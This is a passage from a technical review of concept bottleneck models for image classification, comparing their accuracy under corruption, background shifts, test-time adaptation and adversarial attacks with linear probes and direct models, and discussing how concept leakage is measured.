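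A low-level shift may change the concept scores. For example, noise might lower the score for "curved beak" although the beak has not changed. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one CBM's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 82.6%, slightly more than that of a linear probe on the same features, which fell from 93.3% to 84.1%. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that a linear probe outperformed all three CBMs tested, on both clean and corrupted images.

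The predictor may fail when concept frequencies change, even if the scores are accurate. In Metashift, a collection of cat and dog pictures, the training cats appear with sofas or beds and the training dogs with benches or bikes. In the test pictures, both appear with shelves. Even if a describer detected every bed correctly, the predictor would still have learned that beds indicate cats. The same type of CBM fell from 97.9% to 84.5%.

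Finally, the concept set may be so incomplete that no predictor using it could be right both before and after the shift. In the Waterbirds test, waterbirds and landbirds each appear on their own kind of background in training, and the backgrounds are swapped at test time. The concepts for this CBM came from categories such as nature, colour and texture, and none described a part of a bird. Its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 32.0%, which is worse than guessing, while the linear probe's fell to 54.1%.

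The CBM in this last result is effectively a linear probe restricted to scenery and colour, and that restriction made it depend more on the background than an unrestricted probe did. The result shows that a careless concept list can make a model learn the wrong features, but it is little evidence about a model that has to describe beaks and feet.

The results on Metashift give the critics less support. All three types of CBM that Choi and colleagues tested on it were about as accurate as the linear probe before the shift, but 3 to 10 points more accurate than the probe after it.

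### The reply: adapt the model at test time

Choi and colleagues respond to these failures by keeping the bottleneck but adjusting it to the shifted images. Their method, CONDA, needs no labels for those images. It first classifies each image with two models that bypass the concepts, CLIP's zero-shot classifier and a linear probe trained on the original data. The prediction with the higher confidence becomes the image's provisional label, or pseudo-label.

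CONDA then makes three adjustments for each batch of images, one for each failure mode. It first changes the concept detectors so that the scores for each pseudo-labelled class resemble the scores for that class in training. It then retrains the predictor on the pseudo-labels and adds a few new concepts, which it learns from the shifted images and names afterwards. On Waterbirds, three of the five added concepts corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks.

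The table gives accuracy after each shift, averaged over classes, for the CBM described above. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

| Shifted test set | Zero-shot, % | Linear probe, % | CBM, % | CBM with CONDA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 61.1 | 54.1 | 32.0 | 60.7 |
| Metashift | 94.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 93.7 |
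| Camelyon17 | 84.6 | 93.7 | 89.7 | 91.2 |

CONDA improves this CBM on all four test sets, by almost 29 points on Waterbirds. But on each set, the adapted model's accuracy is close to or below that of the better of the two models that supplied the pseudo-labels. Those models predict directly from image features, so the gains are weak evidence that the bottleneck helps. When Choi and colleagues used the true labels instead, accuracy on Waterbirds reached 95.4%, which suggests that the quality of the pseudo-labels is what mainly limits accuracy.

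Poor pseudo-labels can also make a model worse. A CBM with automatically learned concepts scored 89.8% on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, better than either source of pseudo-labels, and adaptation lowered its score to 85.1%. With heavy noise added to Metashift, the first two adjustments lowered the score of the CBM in the table from 89.0% to 67.6%.

The adapted model may also keep using the background. On Waterbirds, concepts related to land began to count in favour of "waterbird" because waterbirds now appeared on land. The model had learned the new spurious cue and would presumably need to adapt again if the backgrounds changed back.

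Other researchers have tried different repairs. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) amplifies useful concepts that respond too weakly to unfamiliar images and masks concepts that respond wrongly. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) designs concept representations that stay close to their training distribution, so that a person's corrections still work after a shift. No single repair is likely to cover every case. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that the best way to adapt CLIP itself depends on the shift, and methods that work well on corrupted images are less competitive on natural shifts.

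### Language as training

Even if describers never made mistakes, differences in training data would be a reason to doubt that descriptions themselves make models more robust. Systems that predict from descriptions usually learn from far more language, such as CLIP's captions, attribute labels or text written by GPT-3, than the direct models they are compared with. A direct model could learn from the same material and still have access to the whole photograph.

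Koh and colleagues' results on ordinary bird photographs fit this view. A direct model trained only on species labels had an error rate of 17.5%, which fell to 16.2% when the model also had to learn the attributes as a side task. Models that had to predict through the attributes did worse than both, with error rates between 19.9% and 24.3%. These are in-distribution figures, though, and the results for swapped backgrounds do not include the model with the side task, which would have been the most informative comparison.

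In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a language model that received captions in place of images answered over 75% of questions correctly when large models wrote the captions. The paper still recommends captions as an extra training signal, because training on text alone cannot improve the network that processes the image.

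Some critics doubt that the robustness comes from the language. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness mainly to the distribution of its training data. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, found that ordinary classifiers trained on labels taken from captions can be more robust than CLIP-like models trained on the same data.

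Defenders of the bottleneck can reasonably reply that a direct model trained to recognize beaks as a side task can still use the lake behind the bird to name the species. Training rewards this when the lake is a good clue. A strict bottleneck prevents it, provided that the lake does not affect the description.

### Where the positions part

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute two conflicting findings about attacks on CBMs to how the studies were done. The studies applied different changes and differed in whether they measured concepts or final predictions. In the team's own tests on birds, a CBM changed its answer more often than a direct model, but only one of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On ten classes of everyday objects, neither model changed its answers much.

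The remaining disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Does the description stay correct when the input changes? A bottleneck has little to offer if concepts become as hard to recognise as the label itself.
- Do spurious cues pass through the description? They might do so through leakage or openly, in words such as "lake".
- Do words carry enough information? A caption such as "meat in a refrigerator", an example from *RAVEN* (2026), may be correct in every setting and still be useless to someone looking for chicken thighs.
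- Is the bottleneck or the training responsible for any benefit? Answering this requires a direct model that has learned from the same images, labels and text.

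## Whether the description stays correct when the image changes

Adding noise or blur to a photograph tests the describer directly, because the correct description stays the same. A good describer should give the altered photograph nearly the same scores as the original.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They trained three CBMs on clean photographs from ImageNet and CUB, then tested them on damaged ones. In all three, a frozen CLIP network turns the photograph into an embedding, a concept layer turns the embedding into scores, and a linear predictor turns the scores into a class. Two of the models, Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM, score named concepts, 4,589 of them for ImageNet. The third, DCBM, uses clusters of fragments cut from training photographs as its concepts, so its description is not in words.

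The researchers used ten corruptions, each at five severities. Four came from the standard benchmark: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitate faulty cameras, with dead pixels, missing rows or patches that hide part of the scene.

### Following the damage through the model

The researchers first measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and damaged versions of a photograph, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then compared the order of the concept scores, and finally the accuracy. The table gives averages over the ten corruptions on ImageNet at the highest severity. "Overlap" is the number of concepts in both top-five lists divided by the number in either.

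| | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM | DCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Images whose top concept changes | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Overlap of the top five concepts | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| Accuracy on damaged images | 35% | 32% | 27% |

On the CUB bird dataset, the top concept changed in 89% to 100% of images, and accuracy fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. Gaussian noise was the worst corruption on both datasets. At its most severe, it reduced the three models' accuracy on ImageNet to between 5% and 9%.

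DCBM's scores change most because its processing magnifies small changes. It converts 2,048 nearly equal scores into shares that add up to 1, so each share is tiny and varies little between clean images. It then divides each share by that usual variation. In one photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo, dead pixels lowered the top concept's share from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The usual variation was 0.00003, so the score after division fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model predicted "American egret". A monitor that tracked the shares' total would have missed this, because it was still 1.

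### Does the concept layer amplify the damage?

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues conclude that the embedding keeps most of its direction and that the damage shows mainly in the concept layer. But cosine similarity for the embedding and changes of rank for the concepts are not on a common scale, so comparing them doesn't establish that the concept layer is the weak point.

A cosine similarity of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. Whether that is small depends on what the change does to the classes, because an embedding can apparently keep most of its direction and still lose information the predictor uses. In the same study, when patches hid parts of ImageNet photographs, DCBM's embeddings had a similarity of 0.81 at the harshest severity, and its accuracy fell from 70% to 47%. When a regular grid of pixels was missing from CIFAR-10 images, the similarity was also 0.81, but accuracy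 fell from 95% to 23%.

Changes of rank have the opposite problem, because they can be large even when the scores barely change. Suppose "curved beak" scores 3.1 and "hooked beak" scores 3.0. If the first falls by 0.06 and the second rises by 0.06, the top concept changes, although the description means almost the same thing. Such near-ties are common among thousands of concepts. With the smallest patches, Label-free CBM's top concept changed in 48% of ImageNet photographs, but its accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72%. A new top concept may also be correct, since the comparison is with the model's own scores on the clean image.

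A linear probe on the same embeddings is a better check, because any damage to the embeddings affects it too, but it has no concept layer. The next table gives accuracy on clean images and on images at the middle severity, averaged over the ten corruptions. Zero-shot CLIP is a second reference.

| | ImageNet clean, % | ImageNet damaged, % | Loss (points) | CUB clean, % | CUB damaged, % | Loss (points) |
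|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7 | 56.7 | 23.0 | 81.4 | 59.1 | 22.3 |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5 | 53.2 | 22.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 35.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0 | 49.7 | 22.3 | 77.7 | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| DCBM | 69.8 | 45.1 | 24.7 | 75.8 | 35.1 | 40.7 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 50.7 | 17.6 | 55.4 | 41.0 | 14.4 |

The linear probe outperforms every CBM on both clean and damaged images. For anyone choosing between the two designs, this is the study's most important result, because the probe uses the same network and training photographs as the CBMs.

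The evidence for amplification differs between the two datasets. On ImageNet, the probe loses about as many points as the two CBMs with named concepts, so the dramatic reordering of their concepts seems to reduce accuracy little beyond what the damaged embedding alone would. On CUB, all three CBMs lose 4.6 to 18.4 points more than the probe, so amplification is plausible there. Post-hoc CBM loses the least of the three and is the only one whose CUB concepts are the 112 attributes that people labelled. But its smaller loss can't be attributed to the labels, because the models differ in too many other ways, including the number of concepts and the training of the predictor. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues note that their measurements don't separate how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes.

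Zero-shot CLIP and DCBM are nearly equally accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, with CLIP 1.5 points behind, but CLIP is 5.6 points more accurate on damaged ones. Post-hoc CBM is also more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on clean images and less accurate on damaged ones. So low clean accuracy isn't masking effective robustness in these CBMs.

### Keeping the concepts that move least

Some concepts are more stable than others, which suggests a repair. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues define a shift score for each concept k:

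d_k = average of |score of k on the damaged image − score of k on the clean image|,

where the average is over images, the ten corruptions and the five severities. If a concept scores 0.30 on a clean photograph and 0.26 and 0.20 on two damaged versions, its average shift for that photograph is 0.07. Most concepts move by similar, small amounts, but a minority move two or three times as far.

The repair deletes the concepts with the highest shift scores and trains a new predictor on the rest, using only clean photographs. Retraining is necessary because the old predictor relies on all the concepts, and its accuracy falls sharply if some of them are held constant. The table shows the result for the number of concepts that worked best on damaged training images.

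| | Concepts kept | Gain on damaged images (points) | Accuracy after the repair, % | Linear probe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Label-free CBM | 78% | 1.1 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet, Post-hoc CBM | 78% | 0.7 | 50.4 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet, DCBM | 59% | 1.3 | 46.4 | 56.7 |
| CUB, Label-free CBM | 63% | 3.2 | 42.8 | 59.1 |
| CUB, Post-hoc CBM | 75% | 1.8 | 52.6 | 59.1 |
| CUB, DCBM | 25% | 9.5 | 44.6 | 59.1 |

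Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for Post-hoc CBM on CUB, which lost 1.6. Random concept sets of the same size did worse than the full set every time, so the gain comes from the choice of concepts, not from having fewer of them. All three models also improved on both datasets when the researchers computed the shift scores from nine corruptions and tested on the tenth, so the gain doesn't depend on having seen the test corruption.

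These gains are modest, and none of the repaired models matches the linear probe. The method also needs damaged copies of the training images to find the unstable concepts, so the bottleneck does not provide this robustness by itself.

A low shift score also doesn't always reflect what a concept means. DCBM's most stable concepts come from large, sharp image fragments, and its least stable come from small, thin ones. When the researchers shrank the fragments behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side, the median shift score rose from 0.044 to 0.106, even though the fragments still showed the same things. With 200 concepts kept, selecting by shift score beat random selection by 4.7 points, and choosing the largest fragments accounted for 2.5 of those points.

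Changing the geometry of the concept layer may help more with stability. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) represents images and concepts in a curved space instead of the usual flat one. On corrupted images from 100 everyday classes, the overlap between the concepts active before and after corruption stayed above 0.7 even at the highest severity, about 0.35 higher than for Label-free CBM. Scoring concepts therefore doesn't always lead to heavy reordering.

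### A stable score can still be wrong

Hiding part of the bird is a different test from adding noise. If a patch covers the tail, a model that judges the tail's colour by looking at the tail should become unsure of it, so a score that stays high suggests that the model is relying on something else.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports this test on CUB, using masks of increasing size to cover birds' tails. Even large masks had little effect on the tail colours and shapes that the model had predicted with at least 75% confidence. The paper's explanation is that the model infers the tail from other parts, for example a white tail from a white chest. In some CUB photographs, the tail is hidden but still labelled, which may teach the model to guess.

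This kind of guessing makes the description more stable when the image is damaged, and usually more accurate, as long as white chests and white tails occur together. It fails when familiar parts occur in new combinations, which is one of the shifts that concepts should help with. For example, the model would misdescribe a white-chested bird with a black tail even in a clear photograph.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that each concept refers to and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area. In a model they had constrained to tie concepts to places in the image, blurring the right part lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, and blurring a random area had a much smaller effect. They also tested a concept embedding model, a type of CBM that gives the predictor a list of numbers for each concept as well as a probability. Blurring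 the right part lowered the probability by only 0.034, barely more than blurring a random area did, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of the tests. The blur had affected something the predictor used but had barely changed the concept scores, so the stability of those scores was a misleading measure of this model's robustness.

### Attacks on the concepts and attacks on the answer

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the input from attacks that change the concept scores directly. An attack on the input can target either the concepts or the final answer. Concept bottleneck models appear robust in one study and vulnerable in another, but the two studies attacked different targets.

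Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, searched for tiny changes to an image that would alter its description but not its predicted class. Such an attack could make a medical model report severe bone spurs in a knee without changing its overall grade for the disease. They tested up to 500 images from each of three datasets, leaving out images that the model had already misclassified or described badly.

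Their first attack tried to remove concepts. On CUB, it removed 66% of the concepts it targeted in a jointly trained CBM and 56% in a sequentially trained one. An ordinary attack, which did not target the concepts, removed only 1%, so the descriptions were vulnerable mainly to attacks designed to change them. A second attack added false concepts, about 30% as many as were originally present. When the researchers combined the two attacks, the overlap between the old and new descriptions of a bird was only 0.20 to 0.25.

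Sequentially trained models were more robust than jointly trained ones in most of these tests. Sinha and colleagues say this is because joint training lets the describer learn concept scores that are spuriously tied to the class. The exception was the combined attack on knee X-rays, which moved the sequential model's scores almost twice as far as the joint model's. A defence that also trains the describer on deliberately altered images reduced successful removals to 23–32% on birds and 1–5% on X-rays.

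These attacks, by design, never changed the predicted class. They show that a description can become wrong while the answer stays right, which defeats the purpose of letting a doctor read it. They can't show whether a bottleneck makes the answer more or less robust, because an ordinary classifier has no concepts to attack.

In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) designed attacks to change the predicted class and measured only class accuracy. An ordinary network was more accurate than the CBMs on clean bird photographs and under the weakest attacks. Under an attack at least five times as strong, the sequential CBM's accuracy exceeded the ordinary network's by 10.7 points and the joint CBM's by 9.03 points. On handwritten digits, the sequential CBM's lead over the ordinary network was 3.67 points.

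To explain the advantage, Rasheed and colleagues measure vulnerability as the size of the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the input changes. In a model of the form f(g(x)), the chain rule makes this rate the product of the describer's rate and the predictor's rate. They argue that the product is smaller for a CBM because its describer discards irrelevant variation, but they assume this filtering rather than establish it. The chain rule does not imply a smaller product. If the describer halves every change and the predictor multiplies the result by ten, the output still changes five times as much as the input.

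The ordinary network had the same layers as the CBMs, including the narrow layer of 112 numbers, but did not learn from attribute labels. The narrow layer therefore can't explain the difference between them. The attribute labels alone are not a good explanation either, because the joint CBM also had them and beat the ordinary network by less than 2 points. The sequential CBM differs from both in that its describer never adjusts to the final task.

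The sequential model may only have seemed robust because the attack worked badly against it. The results after adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacked images, also give some reason for caution. The ordinary network then led the CBMs by about 9% on birds and did better against two attacks that it had not been trained on. A concept layer may help an undefended network, but it did not replace adversarial training in these tests.

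### Changing the picture or changing the bird

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to explain the conflict by testing both kinds of change on the same models. They used a generator, a network that produces an image from a list of numbers. A geometric change adds random noise to those numbers. A semantic change reverses some of the generator's concepts before it produces the image, so a white wing might no longer be white. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a Post-hoc CBM built on the same network, using only images for which both models initially made the same prediction. The table shows how often each model's prediction then changed on bird images, with 15 concepts available to reverse.

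| Change to the image | Ordinary model, % | CBM, % |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest random noise | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Strongest random noise | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| One concept reversed | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Five concepts reversed | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| Ten concepts reversed | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) changed its answer more often than the ordinary model in all nine settings tested, but after correction for multiple tests the difference was significant only when five concepts were reversed (p = 0.032). On RIVAL-10, a set of images of everyday objects in ten classes, even reversing ten of the 18 concepts changed only 6.2% of the ordinary model's answers and 6.1% of the CBM's.

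A changed answer can be correct. If the generator alters five of a bird's 15 attributes, the new image may well show another species, and a good classifier should change its prediction. Even the random noise sometimes changed the bird, reversing about two concepts on average at the middle strength. These figures measure sensitivity, and a model that predicts from attributes should be sensitive to changes in them.

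Zhang, Hu and colleagues also computed guarantees with a method called randomised smoothing. It classifies many randomly altered versions of an image and takes the most common answer. The larger the majority, the larger the change that provably cannot overturn it. For random noise of size σ, the guarantee covers every change up to

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.10 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is about 0.128. On birds at this noise level, the average was 0.103 for the ordinary model and 0.092 for the CBM, a small advantage for the ordinary model.

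For reversed concepts, the guarantee is a number of reversals, and which model had the higher guarantee depended on the task. The researchers added ten classes to RIVAL-10, either similar to the original ones or very different from them. At one noise setting, the average guarantee with similar classes was 0.91 reversals for the CBM and 0.83 for the ordinary model. With dissimilar classes, it was 0.90 for the CBM and 0.96 for the ordinary model.

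Their other results cast doubt on their suggestion that bottlenecks are most useful when classes are similar. At a higher noise setting, the CBM's advantage with similar classes disappeared. The advantage also depended on the type of network. In one test with ten similar classes added, random noise changed 9.9% of the ordinary ResNet-50's answers and 7.4% of its CBM's. In a comparable test with DenseNet-161, noise changed 9.1% of the ordinary model's answers and 12.2% of the CBM's.

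The clearest contrast between the CBM and the ordinary model came from attacks on the generated birds. The CBM kept more correct answers when the attacker could adjust the generator's input numbers, with 37.5% versus 29.5% under the weaker attack and 23.5% versus 8% under the stronger one. The ordinary model did better when the attacker could adjust the concepts, with 72% versus 60.5% under the weaker attack and 44% versus 41% under the stronger one.

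Zhang, Hu and colleagues use this to explain the earlier conflict, arguing that a bottleneck protects against some changes but gives an attacker a new target for others. A simpler possible explanation is that one earlier study measured concepts and the other measured answers, so both results could hold for the same model. The new attacks don't exactly repeat either experiment, because they change what the generator draws, whereas the earlier attacks made barely visible changes to existing images. The evidence from generated birds also covers only CBMs added to an already trained network. It can't settle whether Rasheed and colleagues' sequential model owed its advantage to its concepts, because that model's describer learned from attribute labels.

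## Whether background cues pass through: the bird experiments

Swapping the background in a bird photo removes a cue that was reliable in training but leaves the bird unchanged. This tests whether a description of the photo keeps that cue from reaching the predictor.

### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues built a test of this kind, called TravelingBirds, from the CUB photographs. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of place. In training, each of the 200 species has its own type of place, chosen at random, so the place identifies the species perfectly. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appear on forest paths. For the test, the researchers reshuffled the places to make them misleading, so the cuckoos appear in coffee shops. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers.

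Koh and colleagues compared a direct model with independently, sequentially and jointly trained bottlenecks. If c is the true attributes, L_C the loss for wrong attributes and L_Y the loss for wrong species, training minimises the following:

- Independent: L_C(g(x), c) for the describer g and L_Y(f(c), y) for the predictor f.
- Sequential: the same loss for the describer, then L_Y(f(g(x)), y) for the predictor.
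- Joint: L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c) for both at once, with λ = 0.01 for birds.

The table shows error rates on ordinary CUB photographs and on TravelingBirds.

| Model | Species error, ordinary, % | Species error, TravelingBirds, % | Attribute error, ordinary, % | Attribute error, TravelingBirds, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17.5 | 62.7 | – | – |
| Direct, with attributes as a side task | 16.2 | not reported | – | – |
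| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The bottleneck models were less accurate than the direct model on ordinary photographs, but their OOD accuracy, measured after the backgrounds changed, was 13 to 14.5 points higher. We can't calculate effective robustness because the two sets of results come from separately trained models. Koh and colleagues do not report how accurate the TravelingBirds models were on new photographs with the training backgrounds.

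The narrow layer of 112 numbers does not explain the gain, because the direct model had one too. Removing that layer barely changed the direct model's error on ordinary photographs, which became 17.3%. Unlike the direct model, the bottleneck models learned the attributes and had to predict through them. The effects of these two differences cannot be separated without the side-task result.

A bottleneck does not always reduce ordinary accuracy. The paper's other task was to grade arthritis from knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.418 for the joint and sequential bottlenecks, 0.435 for the independent one and 0.441 for the direct model.

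### Which rule is easier to learn

A worked example shows how much the reuse of attributes, Koh and colleagues' explanation for this result, weakens the link between attribute and place.

Suppose 40 of the 200 species have curved beaks, and every species has the same number of photographs. In training, all the black-billed cuckoos are on forest paths and no other species is, so the correlation between the species and the background is 1. The correlation between having a curved beak and being on a forest path is only 0.14, because the other 39 curved-beaked species appear elsewhere. For an attribute that only ten species have, the minimum Koh and colleagues allowed, the correlation with each of the ten places where those species appear would be 0.31.

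Yet the 40 places together predict the curved beak as perfectly as the forest path predicts the cuckoo.

A network only needs to learn to recognise forest paths to identify the cuckoo by its background. It would need to learn 40 unrelated types of place, each from about 30 training photographs, to score "curved beak" by the background. About 1,200 training photographs show the curved beak itself, so the beak is probably easier to learn in this case. The background might be easier to learn than a small or often hidden part, such as a tail.

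The attribute errors give a rough idea of how much the describers used the background. A describer that used only the background would give each test bird the attributes of the species paired with that background in training. It would be wrong about 32% of the time for an attribute that 40 of 200 species have. According to Koh and colleagues, an attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, on average. At that rate, the background-only describer would be wrong about 18% of the time, and a describer that always answered "no" would be wrong about 10% of the time.

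The actual error rate was about 7%, so the describers relied mainly on the birds. But their error rate had roughly doubled, and 7% is not far below the error rate from always answering "no". Some of the increase may be because the pasted images were harder to make out.

Comparing the bottleneck models also helps explain how the background caused errors. The independent model's predictor learned from true attributes, so it could not have learned to infer the place from small differences in the scores. Its species error still doubled, from 24.0% to 48.2%, so the describer's wrong attributes probably caused most of the increase. The sequential model's predictor could have learned from any background information in the scores, but its error was only 1.4 points higher, so leakage was apparently a minor problem in this test.

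Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on both the shift and the choice of concepts. The bottleneck has an advantage on TravelingBirds because the dataset assigns places to species at random, so species with webbed feet have no place in common, although in nature many of them live on water. If all the species with webbed feet appeared on water and no others did, the correlation between "webbed feet" and "water" would be 1, and a model could use the background as a shortcut for the attribute as easily as for the species.

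### Measuring leakage

Concern about leakage arose soon after these experiments. In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues used their handwritten digits to demonstrate leakage in soft scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) traced concept scores back to the pixels and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The scores for wing pattern and leg colour, for example, depended on the whole bird. Havasi and colleagues showed in 2022 that soft scores can carry information about the label that hard values do not, and many researchers came to see thresholding as a solution.

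Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed separate measures for extra information about the label and for information that one concept's score carries about other concepts. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, use the measure of label information to compare models. For a predicted score ĉ, a true concept c and a label y, it is

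leakage = max(0, I(ĉ;y)/H(y) − I(c;y)/H(y)),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. With 200 equally common species, H(y) is 7.64 bits. The true value of "curved beak", if 40 species have one, provides 0.72 bits of information about the species, or 9.4% of the total. Suppose the describer gives slightly higher scores to 20 of those 40 species because of their backgrounds. The score then provides 0.92 bits, or 12.1%, and the leakage is about 0.026.

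Alshami and colleagues found that soft scores leaked more than hard ones and that training for higher concept accuracy could reduce leakage. Models with hard scores were often less accurate on the final task and difficult to train.

This measure would not detect leakage in a describer that identified the species from the background and then output that species' listed attributes. Every score would come from the background, but the measured leakage would be zero because the scores would contain no more information about the species than the true attributes do.

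Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a score can predict a concept while also encoding other things. They add a training penalty for any information in a score beyond its concept. That penalty would not prevent the species lookup either, since the reported attributes contain no information beyond their concepts.

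### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of how CBMs reach their accuracy on CUB. The usual attribute lists use a majority vote for each species, so if more than half of the annotated photographs of crows show black wings, every crow counts as having black wings. These lists agree with the annotations of individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. They may disagree because the pose hides a part, because males and females differ, or because only one crowdworker annotated each photograph. Keeping only the annotators' most confident judgements raises agreement to 84%. A model that scores 95% against the species lists must therefore often predict attributes that are not visible in the photograph, which it can do by recognising the species.

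The researchers then tested how well the attributes alone identify a species by giving several classifiers the true annotations of each photograph without the image. The best classifier named only 37.5% of the birds correctly, whereas widely used CBMs exceed 70%. An image model could score above 37.5% using only the attributes, because the annotations are noisy and the model may detect gradations that yes-or-no labels leave out. But the result suggests that much of the accuracy of these CBMs comes from something other than the listed attributes.

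Thresholding did little to remove the extra information. A linear classifier identified species with 69.0% accuracy from the soft scores of a jointly trained CBM and 68.5% from the hard values, because the species-level lists identify the species even as hard values. In a CBM trained on the annotations of individual photographs, thresholding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%.

Concept embedding models, which give the predictor extra numbers for each concept, also used species information that was missing from their concept scores. With species-level lists, one such model was 76.9% accurate, but a linear classifier given only its concept scores was 69.7% accurate. Saralajew and colleagues found the missing information in the extra numbers.

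To find out how species information gets into the scores, the researchers limited how much of the picture each score could depend on. The describer that could use the whole picture was built on ResNet-50, and the others on BagNet, which processes small patches separately. They trained all the describers on attributes alone, then trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the scores.

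| Area each score can depend on | Species accuracy from the scores, % | Concept accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 72 | 96 |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 43 | 90 |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 32 | 84 |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 16 | 76 |

Limiting the scores to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy from 72% to 43%, close to what the true attributes support. Training that model on species labels as well raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, because it pushed the scores towards whatever identified the species.

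However, the 29-point drop does not measure the effect of the background. The researchers had cropped these photographs to a box around the bird, which removed much of the scenery, so most of the lost information probably came from other parts of the bird. The two networks also differ in ways other than the image area available to them.

Even small patches often came from the wrong part of the bird. When the model was trained on species-level lists, its strongest response was close to the right part 80% of the time for head attributes, but only 18% for body attributes. The head is a good clue to the species, so the model used it to guess the other attributes. Training on the annotations of individual photographs narrowed the gap, with 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

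### When extra information is harmless

A model that guesses what a bird's belly looks like from its head gives readers a misleading description. But the guessing would not hurt the model's accuracy on TravelingBirds, because the head stays the same when the background changes.

This example supports Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga also proposes a training objective that encourages benign leakage while keeping the model accurate and responsive to corrections. Saralajew and colleagues agree that not all leakage is a defect, but want researchers to find its source before attributing the model's accuracy to the concepts. A bird classifier using only the information in CUB's annotations would be wrong more than half the time, so some additional information is clearly useful.

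Robustness depends on whether the additional information comes from the bird or the background. Neither ordinary accuracy nor the leakage score distinguishes the two, so a test has to change the background.

### When birds of a kind share a background

Waterbirds is in one respect a harder test for a bottleneck than TravelingBirds, because it has only two classes and each appears mostly on its own kind of background in training. An attribute such as "webbed feet" therefore occurs mostly with water, and reusing attributes across classes gives much less protection against background cues. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

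In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) compared several models on Waterbirds and on Pawrious, a set of generated dog pictures. In Pawrious, 90% of the companion dogs in the training data appear on snow and 90% of the working dogs in jungle. GroupDRO trains a direct model to do well on its worst group, but requires a group label for every training picture.

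| Model | Waterbirds average, % | Waterbirds worst group, % | Pawrious average, % | Pawrious worst group, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, ordinary training | 97.3 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 75.6 |
| Label-free CBM | 81.8 | 54.6 | 94.7 | 46.7 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 80.6 | 57.9 | 91.2 | 19.3 |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 85.7 | 72.0 | 97.7 | 87.4 |
| Direct, GroupDRO | 96.0 | 86.0 | 90.8 | 86.7 |

Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM did worse than the ordinary direct model on every measure, the opposite of the TravelingBirds result. The comparison is rough because Eisenberg and colleagues took some figures from other papers, but it is still a clear reason not to generalise from TravelingBirds. These two CBMs also score concepts for the whole picture, so snow or water can appear in the same description as the animal.

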